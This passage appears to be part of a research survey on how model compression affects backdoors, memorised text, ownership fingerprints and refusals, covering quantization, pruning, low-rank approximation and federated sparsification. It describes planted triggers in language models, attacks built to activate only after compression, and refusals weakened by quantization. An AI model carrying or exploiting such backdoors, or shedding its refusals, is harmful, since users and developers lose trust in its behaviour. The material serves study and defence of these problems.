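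Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern, so facts may be lost early more because storing many of them takes a lot of capacity than because of how pruning selects weights. A backdoor depends on both kinds of ability, since the trigger is in the prompt but the link from the trigger to the response has to be stored in the weights. This single link needs far less capacity than a large store of facts.

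In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found that compression can even improve a model's recall of rare facts. Their method, LASER, keeps only the strongest singular directions of selected weight matrices. Applying it to one layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0%. The gains were largest for facts that appeared least often in the training data.

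Sharma and colleagues examined what LASER had removed by keeping only the weak directions. The model then tended to answer with common words such as "of", or with a wrong answer of the right type. The strong directions contained the correct fact, but the weak ones had kept the model from answering with it.

The gain was much smaller on Llama 2, from 35.6% to 37.6%, and LASER searches for the matrix and rank that work best on each task. The result still conflicts with the simple idea that weak directions hold the rare material, and it seems to conflict with Merullo and colleagues' finding that the rarest relations lost most. One possible explanation is that LASER's gains came from facts the model had been getting wrong, while the losses in OLMo-2 came from facts it had been getting right. A half-learned backdoor could behave like the facts in GPT-J and become more reliable after truncation.

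### One rule instead of many items

A backdoor is one rule that applies to many inputs, unlike a memorised string. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the response agrees with the user. If someone types that phrase and guesses that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model answers Quito. The same rule works for almost every test question, and it has a short description, a property stressed in the third view.

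When inputs share a rule, their contributions to the average curvature add up. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 inputs in the earlier example are memorised passages, each with its own direction. Each direction still has an average curvature of 0.1. If the 100 inputs are instead triggered prompts that all use the same direction, that direction has an average curvature of 10, ten times that of the shared skill. Removing flat directions would therefore delete the memorised passages but keep the backdoor.

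As with calibration text, that result requires a sample that includes triggered prompts. Otherwise the backdoor's direction would be among the first to go.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, show that which labels a network loses first can depend on the sample used to measure curvature. They trained a small image classifier on data with 10% false labels, then removed flat directions from the whole network. When they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images, the classifier lost the false labels before the true ones. This pattern no longer held when the sample also included mislabelled images, although it persisted in some individual layers.

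Another of their experiments more closely resembles a backdoor. A small transformer learned to infer the hidden rule linking inputs to outputs in a series of examples. When its training data contained few rules, it eventually memorised them and became worse at inferring new ones. Removing flat directions from one layer weakened the memorised rules and recovered about half of the lost ability. Each memorised rule applied to any number of inputs, yet the model still stored at least part of it in flat directions, so a behaviour that follows a rule evidently doesn't always look important on average.

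The comparison is also complicated by the model's confidence, which affects how flat a behaviour looks. Both groups estimate curvature with the Fisher information, in which a choice between two outputs contributes in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 when the outputs are equally likely but only 0.0099 when the model is 99% certain. A backdoor trained to near-certainty can therefore look flat even on triggered prompts. Rounding errors might leave it working, because a small drop in confidence would not change the output, while an edit that deletes flat directions could remove it. Models also recite memorised passages with high confidence, so dilution may not be the only reason those passages look flat.

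### Redundant and borrowed machinery

Backdoors may also have protection that memorised strings lack. Some early-layer weights carried a readable trace of the trigger, but when Khilar reset them to their base values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. No single block of four layers was necessary, although the first eight of the model's 32 layers were necessary together. This redundancy resembles the overlapping features that Khalid and colleagues propose for common diseases, and it might help a backdoor survive errors scattered across the weights. But resetting some weights is different from rounding all of them, and the models were small and trained on an artificial task.

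A backdoor can also rely on parts of the model that ordinary inputs use. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German. They compared the ten attention heads that mattered most to each trigger with the ten that mattered most to continuing normal text in the language it switches to. The overlap was equivalent to three to six shared heads, when chance would give almost none.

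If other backdoors work this way, compression could not easily remove the response without damaging an ordinary ability. It would be more likely to break the connection from the trigger to the shared heads. Update compression also keeps the base model at full precision, which would help protect those heads if the base already had the ability. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way or need their own.

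### Measurements that could settle the question

No published work seems to have measured whether a backdoor's directions look flat or steep on average, or to have compared backdoors with memorised strings from the same compressed update. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that backdoors survive 8-bit rounding, but this does not show whether compression affects backdoors and memorised strings differently, because Sasi's models also kept at least 97% of their recitation at 8 bits.

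One test would adapt an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues. They found the directions to which a classifier's output for a single image was most sensitive, removed nine of them and tested the other images. In the network with false labels, removing the directions for one mislabelled image left accuracy on the mislabelled set at 99.8%, as expected if the memories were separate. In a network that had memorised images of pure noise, removing the directions for one noise image reduced accuracy on the noise set from 100% to 75.6%, so those memories must have shared some directions. The same could be done with the directions for one triggered prompt. If the backdoor then failed on other triggered prompts but the model otherwise worked normally, that would be evidence of a shared rule. If it failed only on the chosen prompt, the backdoor would look more like a collection of memorised items.

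The models in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) could be used to compare backdoors with memorised strings directly. Each model has eight backdoors, triggered by three random words. Two of the backdoors produce a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", which is close to a memorised string. Others follow a rule, such as switching the language or writing in capitals, so their wording changes with the prompt. Training a similar model with some random strings added to the data, then compressing its weight update, would show whether the fixed sentences and random strings are lost at higher bit rates than the rule-based behaviours. The random strings should appear in training as often as the triggers, because a difference in frequency could otherwise explain the result.

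The responses also need to be the same length. At 99% accuracy per token, a model fails to complete 28% of 32-token strings but only 5% of five-token ones. A backdoor that disables refusals may need to control only the first few words, after which the base model can continue the answer without the backdoor. It could therefore outlast a long memorised passage even if compression damaged every token equally.

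## Do planted triggers and refusals survive other kinds of compression?

Researchers have tested backdoors under whole-model compression, mostly in image classifiers. The backdoors usually survive, and in one case a backdoor still worked after the network had lost much of the skill it was trained for.

### Backdoors in compressed image classifiers

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They put a small white square in the corner of 10% of the training images and labelled them all as class 0. The table shows how the trained networks performed after quantization.

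| Dataset | Measure | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ordinary images | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoor success | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| GTSRB | Accuracy on ordinary images | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| GTSRB | Backdoor success | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

The 8-bit results are weaker evidence than they look. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which by default converts a network's fully connected layers but not its convolutional layers. ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer, which holds about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights when there are ten classes. If they kept the defaults, nearly all of the network would have stayed at full precision, which would explain why the scores didn't change.

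The 4-bit version rounded the convolutions too. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy, and the network kept only about half of its accuracy above that level. The backdoor kept about nine-tenths of its strength, so compression damaged the network's ordinary skill more than the backdoor. The backdoor figure may be somewhat inflated, because a badly damaged network could put many images in class 0 whether or not they contain the square.

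A bound proved by Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, suggests why a backdoor might hold out longer. Let γ be the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds that of the runner-up. If compression changes the weights by Δθ, it can change the network's answer only if

γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

where L measures how sensitive the scores are to the weights on that input. The same reasoning applies to a triggered image if "correct" means the attacker's class. Thousands of images with an identical square and an identical label could easily teach a network a large margin, whereas ordinary photographs of cats and dogs include many close calls. Rounding would then change the close calls first. But L could also be higher for triggered images, and pruning removed many memorised passages despite the models' high confidence in them.

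Evans and Tanner also trained backdoored models as controls for another experiment. The trigger was a white square in the image models and a word in the question-answering models. The controls included Phi-2, a small language model.

| Control model and data | Compression | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Rank 10 to 8 | 84.9% → 84.9% | 97.0% → 97.0% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | Rank 200 to 190 | 57.2% → 57.0% | 99.3% → 99.3% |
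| Phi-2, questions about a text | Rank 2,560 to 1,500 | 91.5% → 92.0% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-2, questions about a text | 20% of weights pruned | 91.0% → 88.5% | 100% → 100% |

Most of this compression was mild, and it barely changed accuracy either. Evans and Tanner had also trained the controls to respond to the trigger in compressed form, so some of the backdoors' durability came from that training. They attribute the high success rates to the trigger being easy to learn.

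Pruning once looked like a remedy for backdoors. In 2018, Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg proposed Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that barely activate on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the network. The idea is that a backdoor relies on neurons that ordinary inputs don't use. The method applies the first view, using clean data to identify which neurons are unimportant.

Later results for the dormant-neuron approach are mixed at best. Pandey and Ye flagged any network in which more than 0.1% of neurons were dormant, and this test missed the backdoor in every network, even at full precision. They tested detection rather than removal, and they did not tune the threshold. Pruning that does not target dormant neurons has done little to remove backdoors from language models, for example in the Phi-2 control and in the adapters that Huo and colleagues pruned by 30%.

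### Harmless triggers that prove ownership

Some developers plant a backdoor in their own model to prove ownership. They train the model to give a chosen reply to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives the same reply, it is probably a copy. These backdoors, called fingerprints, are narrow but harmless, so they can help show whether narrowness alone makes a behaviour fragile. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends testing fingerprints under quantization, pruning and merging, since a thief may do any of these to a stolen model.

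Most fingerprints in these tests survive quantization. On average across four models, those in *FPEdit* (2025) worked almost perfectly at both 8 and 4 bits, and those in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also remained effective. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that its own fingerprint survived quantization and pruning, but that an earlier design, SF, did not reliably survive quantization even when the owner could send 1,024 queries.

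Pruning does more damage. In *CTCC* (2025), IF, a widely used earlier fingerprint, fell to a 0% success rate after either random or importance-based pruning removed 20% of the model. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that its own fingerprint's success rate dropped below 30% under three of four pruning methods, two of which removed only 5% of the model. A rival fingerprint, HashChain, held up fairly well under all four. All of these behaviours are narrow, so the differences in survival must come from how developers designed and trained them.

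A statistical test could still detect the weakened EverTracer fingerprint, scoring above 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fu and Gao found similar traces of backdoors in models whose attack rate had fallen to zero.

Merging, which combines the weights of two models, is closer to scaling down an update than to rounding it. *FPEdit* covers the case of a fingerprinted Llama 2-7B merged with the chat version of the same model. With equal weights, the result would be

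W = W_base + ½ ΔW_fingerprint + ½ ΔW_chat

The fingerprint is then at half strength, whereas one-bit coding leaves a Gaussian update at 0.64. The chat update may also interfere with it. *FPEdit* describes merging as a challenge for fingerprints because of this dilution. Fingerprints that survive 4-bit rounding but fail after merging would fit the second view, in which the remaining share of the update matters more than the precision of its values. These comparisons don't measure preferential loss, because none of them includes a useful skill from the same update.

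### Refusals under quantization

If quantization weakens refusals, it can make a model more dangerous even without an attacker. Developers teach refusals in safety training, which follows pretraining and may change the weights only slightly. If rounding erases these small changes, as it did with many unlearning updates, refusals should disappear before general knowledge and fluency.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites other 2025 work in which quantized models lost their safeguards but still predicted text well. It attributes this to quantizers minimising the error in reproducing weights or layer outputs, which doesn't measure whether the model still refuses.

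*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses of refusals. It tested 45 quantized versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of these versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while a measure of answer quality stayed roughly level or improved. Seven of the ten were 4-bit models made with AWQ or GPTQ, and the study included only 11 such models. Under GPTQ, refusals fell by 68 points in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and by 12 points in Mistral-7B.

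Other formats did much less harm. GGUF is a family of formats popular for running models on personal computers. Its versions from 8 bits down to about 4 bits changed the refusal rate, as scored by an AI judge, by less than 3 points in every model. Larger losses appeared at 2 and 3 bits.

AWQ and GPTQ both use calibration text. If that text contained no harmful requests, the pattern would fit the water-filling argument. But the small Llama's quality score also rose by more than 8 points after quantization, and rounding should not improve a model that much. Some other difference between the versions, such as how the software formatted prompts, may have affected both scores.

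Kadadekar also checked the refusal direction in models quantized with AWQ and GPTQ. Its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every model, including those whose refusal rates fell sharply. Quantization left the direction nearly unchanged, so the damage must be in how the models used it or in something else that refusal depends on.

### Refusals can also increase

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, added controls that earlier audits lacked. The study tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in two ways. In one test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and checked whether the model continued into harmful content. In the other, the model responded to 400 jailbreak prompts without a prewritten opening.

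At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful answers significantly more often, while Llama-3.2-3B complied with significantly fewer jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

To find out why, Kaya perturbed the weights by as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in other patterns. Some perturbations were random, and one reversed the sign of every rounding error. The table gives percentage-point changes in harmful compliance.

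| Version of the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, answer begun for it | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Ordinary 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Random errors of the same size, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| 4-bit rounding errors with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M, a GGUF format | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Random errors of the same size had roughly zero effect on average, whereas they should have weakened refusals too if refusals were simply fragile. Even at half its size, the real rounding error made Llama 5.8 points less compliant, although the model's predictions on harmless text hardly changed. Reversing the error reversed the estimated effect in both models, though neither reversed result was significant by itself.

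The Llama result counts against the idea that rounding returns a model to its state before safety training, because that should have made it refuse less. Quantization didn't make the model better at recognising harm either, since its refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken or strengthen refusals, and that moderate 4-bit quantization has sometimes left models as trustworthy as before or more so.

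Kadadekar and Kaya disagree even about the same model, Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that it refused 21 to 23 points less often after AWQ or GPTQ. Kaya found that AWQ made no clear difference and GPTQ lowered compliance by 5.2 points. They used different prompts and software, and two quantizers with the same name can round the weights differently. Kaya also had to leave out the GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B because it was so badly broken. A result for one quantized file is therefore poor evidence about another, even if both have the same labels.

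Individual answers were also unstable. Quantizing to 8 bits changed the judge's verdict on 3% to 10% of the prompts with a pre-written opening, but changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Some of the results on one-bit coding differ by only a few successes in 100 prompts, and this instability could easily account for differences that small.

*Q-realign* (2026) adjusts quantization settings to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened, and did so for a 7-billion-parameter model in 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The order of quantization and fine-tuning may also matter. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that models lose their safety training more readily if developers quantize them before fine-tuning them. Training data can weaken safety too, so *Q-resafe* (2025) tests quantization combined with training examples that are useful, stress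 obedience or are openly harmful.

### Training with compression in mind

If compression naturally removes some behaviours before others, that order may not hold when someone has trained the model to defeat it. An attacker who expects compression can make a harmful behaviour survive it, or produce a model that behaves well until someone else compresses it. Researchers had already demonstrated the second attack with quantization and pruning, and Evans and Tanner extended it to low-rank approximation, in image classifiers and a language model.

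These demonstrations show that compression can't guarantee safety, even if it removes ordinary backdoors. Pandey and Ye recommend looking for backdoors before quantization, because the one detector that worked in their study found both backdoors at full precision and neither at 8 bits. But that check would miss a behaviour that appears only after compression, so a developer would need to test both the original model and the exact compressed version that users will run.

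### Compressing updates in every round of training

In federated learning, compression can happen hundreds of times during training, rather than once afterwards as in the cases so far. Many participants train a shared model on their own data, and in each round they send updates to a server, which averages them. Sending every value would be slow, so participants often compress their updates. *FedSparQ* (Medjadji, Alawadi and colleagues, 2025) cut the data sent by 90% without losing accuracy on image tasks. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) applies similar methods to language models and stores each transmitted value in 2 bits.

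Two kinds of compression are common. Top-k compression sends the k entries of an update that are largest in magnitude and replaces the rest with zeros. Sign compression sends the sign of every entry, sometimes with a shared scale. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) uses the mean absolute value as the scale, which is also BitDelta's initial scale.

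Compressing gradients to their signs, without a scale, can lose a rare, strong signal. In one of Karimireddy and colleagues' examples, the gradient for a single weight is +4 in a quarter of the steps and −1 in the rest. Its average is +0.25, but the average of its signs is −0.5, so training on the signs moves the weight the wrong way.

Error feedback corrects this by storing whatever compression removed and adding it to the next update. If g is the current gradient, γ the step size and e the stored remainder, each round computes

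p = γg + e

sends the compressed version C(p), and stores a new remainder, p − C(p).

Suppose an update has two entries and only the larger can be sent each round. A common skill adds 1.0 to one entry every round, and a rare behaviour adds 0.3 to the other.

| Round | Skill waiting | Rare behaviour waiting | Sent | Stored for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | Skill, 1.0 | Rare, 0.3 |
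| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Skill, 1.0 | Rare, 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Skill, 1.0 | Rare, 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Rare, 1.2 | Skill, 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | Skill, 2.0 | Rare, 0.3 |

With error feedback, the rare behaviour's entire accumulated update is transmitted in round 4, whereas none of it would ever be transmitted otherwise. If the rare signal appeared only once every ten rounds, the accumulated update would still be transmitted, but in round 40.

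Karimireddy and colleagues proved that if the compressor always keeps at least a share δ of an update's squared length, the mean squared size of the stored remainder is at most 4(1 − δ)γ²σ²/δ², where γ is the step size and σ² is an upper bound on the mean squared size of the gradients. Because the remainder can't grow indefinitely, the information gets through eventually, though a small δ allows a long delay.

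Compressing a finished update once offers no such second chance, so using one bit per value in every round is different from using it only for the final update.

### Backdoors under sparse updates

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) uses top-k compression as a defence. Each device clips its update, scaling it down if its length exceeds a limit. The server averages the updates, adds the stored remainder and changes only the k weights with the largest totals. An attacker who wants to change other weights needs large values to reach the top k, but clipping limits the size of each device's update.

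They tested SparseFed on four image datasets, in simulations where attackers controlled about 2% to 3% of the devices and sent identical updates. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time on every dataset with clipping alone, but SparseFed reduced this to 23% on CIFAR-100 and less than 5% on the other three.

SparseFed's accuracy on the main task depended on k, the number of weights it changed per round. In a test without attackers, it reached 87.0% with k at 50,000 and 79.8% with k at 1,000, compared with 88.0% for clipping alone. Panda and colleagues set k to 1,000 for most of the attack results, so those came with a noticeable loss of accuracy. SparseFed still weakened the attacks far more than the main task, which resembles preferential loss.

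SparseFed uses error feedback, so the attackers' signal should get through eventually, but training may have ended first. If each of the 100,000 devices in the CIFAR-10 test took part once, 100 at a time, there were 1,000 rounds. At 1,000 weight changes per round, the server could make at most a million changes to a network of 7 million weights. Delay can't be the whole explanation, because SparseFed also stopped the attack on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, where the same calculation allows about 40 million changes to a network of 40 million weights.

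Updates from honest devices probably helped by counteracting the attack. On FEMNIST, the attackers tried to make the network read every 7 as a 1, but honest devices had plenty of correctly labelled 7s. On the other datasets, the attackers gave wrong labels to individual images they had chosen, which is closer to making the network memorise examples than to planting a trigger. Honest updates would counteract a backdoor with a secret trigger less, because honest data contain no examples with the trigger.

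Panda and colleagues' theory offers another reason. Small changes early in training alter every later gradient, so the effect of an attack can compound. They bound the final distance between the poisoned and clean models by

Λ(1 + wc)^Λ (ρ + 2γ)

Here Λ is the sum of the learning rates, c measures how strongly gradients react to changes in the model, ρ limits the attacker's contribution per round, and γ is now the amount that top-k leaves out. Without sparsification, γ is zero and w is the number of weights. With sparsification, w is at most 2k, which slows the compounding, but the omitted values add error. The bound limits how far the model drifts from the clean one, but a model close to the clean one can still contain a backdoor.

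Later attacks did better. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested two trigger-based attacks, F3BA and DBA, against SparseFed. These are the results on CIFAR-10.

| Round | Accuracy during the F3BA attack | F3BA success | DBA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 39.0% | 12.4% | 10.1% |
| 50 | 46.5% | 34.3% | 20.3% |
| 75 | 51.2% | 56.2% | 25.6% |

At round 25, the network had learned a good deal about ordinary images, but the backdoors succeeded at close to the 10% rate expected by chance with ten classes. Fifty rounds later, the stronger attack succeeded more than half the time. Error feedback should produce this order, with the common skill learned first and the rare behaviour later. But the result doesn't prove that error feedback was responsible, because attackers who poison round after round would usually make progress without compression too.

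In other experiments, reported in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning* (2020), sparsifying the gradients weakened a backdoor without hurting the main task, even though the sender accumulated the omitted values to send later. The participants held different features of the same examples, and fewer than 1% of them were backdoor examples.

Results for top-k alone are less encouraging against attacks that aim to ruin the whole model. *The Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks in Federated Learning with Compression* (2025) found that top-k greatly helped spiking networks, which communicate in brief pulses, but made hardly any difference to ordinary ones. *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020) warns that error feedback may carry a wrong combined update into later rounds. In *BROADCAST* (2021), attackers used error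 feedback to recover as much as possible of what top-k had removed from their updates. The defence still worked because the server combined updates by a method that resists outliers instead of taking a plain average.

Several defences therefore compare participants' updates with each other instead of relying on compression to discard the right values. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, adjusted the learning rate for each weight according to the signs of the participants' updates, which eliminated some backdoors and greatly weakened others. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (2024) sparsifies each update, then reduces the influence of those that diverge from the rest when combining them.

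Backdoors can also spread through adapters for language models. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) studies organisations that exchange adapters directly, without a central server. An organisation that poisoned its own adapter could pass a backdoor to others that had never trained on a poisoned example. Their models then refused any prompt containing the trigger. The paper's defence has each organisation inspect incoming adapters and reject suspicious ones before merging.
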